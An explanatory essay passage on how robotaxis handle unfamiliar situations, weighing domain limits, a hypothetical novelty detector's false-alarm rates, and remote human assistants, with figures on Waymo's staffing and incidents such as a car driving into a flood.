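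A human operator can keep an automated system within its limits, as a pilot does by staying out of extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous car has to do this for itself. It must not start a trip outside its domain, and it needs a safe response when an unforeseen event pushes it out of that domain mid-trip. Public officials can now also change where the cars may drive. Automotive Fleet reports that under California's updated rules, driverless cars may not enter an area that has been closed to them during an incident, and those already inside must leave.

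### Stopping when a case looks unfamiliar

If a car can detect that a situation is unfamiliar, it can slow down, stop or request help instead of guessing. This challenges premise 3, because a system that recognizes an unseen type of situation doesn't have to fail on it. It is hard, though, to separate a few unfamiliar cases from an enormous number of familiar ones.

An imaginary fleet of cars has a million encounters a day, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. The cars mishandle a fifth of the unfamiliar encounters and one in 100,000 of the familiar ones, so without a detector they fail about 210 times a day. A detector could stop a car whenever an encounter looks strange enough. The table shows one such detector at three settings. The last column assumes that one stop in 1,000 causes a failure of its own, such as a rear-end collision.

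| Setting | Unfamiliar cases caught | False alarms on familiar cases | Stops per day | Failures the detector misses | Failures including those caused by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 50% | 0.015% | 650 | 110 | 111 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 30 | 41 |
| Cautious | 99% | 10% | 100,890 | 11 | 112 |

At the middle setting, 92% of the stops are unnecessary. The detector is wrong about only 1% of familiar encounters, but these outnumber unfamiliar ones by 999 to one. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. If stopping were harmless, the middle setting would barely meet the carmakers' 99.997% target. If stops are slightly dangerous, it misses the target, and the cautious setting is no safer than the relaxed one.

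The imaginary detector is also very good. On the measure that Yona and colleagues used for language models, it would score about 0.995 out of 1 if its outputs for familiar and unfamiliar cases each followed a bell curve. Language models usually score no more than 0.85 on factual questions. On the same assumption, a detector that scored 0.85 and caught 90% of unfamiliar cases would raise false alarms on about 43% of familiar ones. These scores don't predict how well a car's detector would do, because factual questions are very different from road scenes and a car can combine several sensors. They do show that a detector can be much better than chance and still raise many false alarms.

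Evidence from driving is thinner. The dashcam test by Manalu and colleagues contained no ordinary clips, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Koopman says that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident on edge cases and that the problem is far from solved. Waymo's cars have been both too cautious and not cautious enough. During the San Francisco power cut, they asked for confirmation at some dark traffic signals, although they could usually handle such signals. In the April flood, a car detected the water but drove on.

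Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. As Shin and Chung found with image classifiers, a detector may mistake a rare example of something known for something new, which would make the car stop for scenes it could handle. Missing a dangerous scene is more worrying. A detector that looks for strange objects would miss a worker holding a stop sign, because both the worker and the sign are familiar. Catching such cases requires judging whether the car's planned response is right, which is nearly as hard as driving well.

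Stopping can cause problems that don't show up in crash counts. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that stopped to avoid a crash and blocked emergency crews. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. None of them definitely harmed anyone, but each delayed or distracted people dealing with an emergency.

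### Asking a person for help

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, people in an office who answer a car's questions or suggest a plan when it is unsure. This attacks premise 3 from another direction, because a case that is new to the car may be easy for a human. Koopman thinks that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without such help, except within very narrow limits. He gives four conditions for it to work:

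1. The car has to know when to ask.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the car asked. A live picture may not show whether a person lying on the ground tripped or was hit by the car, or whether the car has just passed a "road closed" sign.
3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
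4. The company has to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, because the car usually can't catch them.

Waymo has failed to meet at least two of these conditions. The car that drove into the flood should have asked for help or stopped, and the assistant who said that a school bus had no active signals gave the car an answer it couldn't check. Koopman says that every incident in the news is a failure to meet one of the four, but this is nearly true by definition, since any mistake a car makes on its own can count as a failure to ask.

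The third condition makes remote help a poor remedy for sudden danger. A car at 65 miles per hour covers more than a third of a mile in 20 seconds, so an assistant who needs that long can't keep it out of a closed lane just ahead. An assistant can help afterwards. Waymo's June remedy for freeway construction zones, described in a filing NHTSA published, included more remote assistance for cars that had already entered one.

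Companies have said little about how much they depend on this help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office began an investigation in February 2026 and wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, but none disclosed how often assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Operator qualifications, response times and network delays varied widely. Waymo did say it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

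That ratio roughly limits how often the cars can request help. If each request took one minute, 70 assistants working nonstop could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. The real rate must be well below this, or cars would often have to wait. At a minute each, the 10,890 stops a day at the table's middle setting would keep about eight assistants busy around the clock, and the cautious setting would need all 70.

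### When every car asks at once

Staffing for an average day fails when many cars need help at once. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars asks one question every five hours, and each answer takes a minute. Ten requests then arrive per minute, and the 70 assistants are busy only a seventh of the time. If a power cut leads 600 cars to ask in the same minute, the last will wait about eight minutes before anyone looks at its question. Cars that reach another dark traffic light and ask again will make the queue longer.

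A company can reduce this risk by letting cars handle more cases without confirmation, or by keeping spare staff for emergencies. Koopman urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. Such a disaster could also cut the connection. Koopman and Widen mention a group of robotaxis that became stranded, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile network. A large earthquake could cause unfamiliar scenes, queues and lost connections all at once, so calculations that treat requests as independent would badly underestimate the danger.

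### Where the remaining error goes

Waymo's crash rates describe a service that includes remote assistants, domain limits and cautious stops. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes is good evidence that this combination works on the roads it has covered, but little evidence of how the car would do alone. The distinction hardly matters to passengers, since nobody offers rides without the supports, but it does matter for predicting what will happen when the company expands into harder conditions or cuts the support per car.

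These supports replace much of the error they remove with other problems. If a car waits a minute for an answer instead of mishandling a strange scene, the passenger is delayed but better off. But a stalled car can also block people who didn't choose the service, such as firefighters. When a company withdraws from freeways, some of its passengers will go with a human driver instead. If robotaxis would have been safer than those drivers, the withdrawal reduces the company's failures but increases the total harm. Nobody has shown that robotaxis are safer on freeways, and their entries into closed lanes are a reason to doubt it.

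If the cars were learning to handle the tail, they would need less help per mile on the same kinds of road. A car that requests help with dark traffic signals as often as ever, for example, is still relying on a person for that part of the tail. At Waymo's disclosed ratio of assistants to cars, the 20,000 cars it reportedly plans for the end of 2027 would need about 470 assistants on duty. A smaller number could mean that the cars had learned to manage alone, or that each assistant was covering more cars, which would leave less spare capacity for the next power cut.
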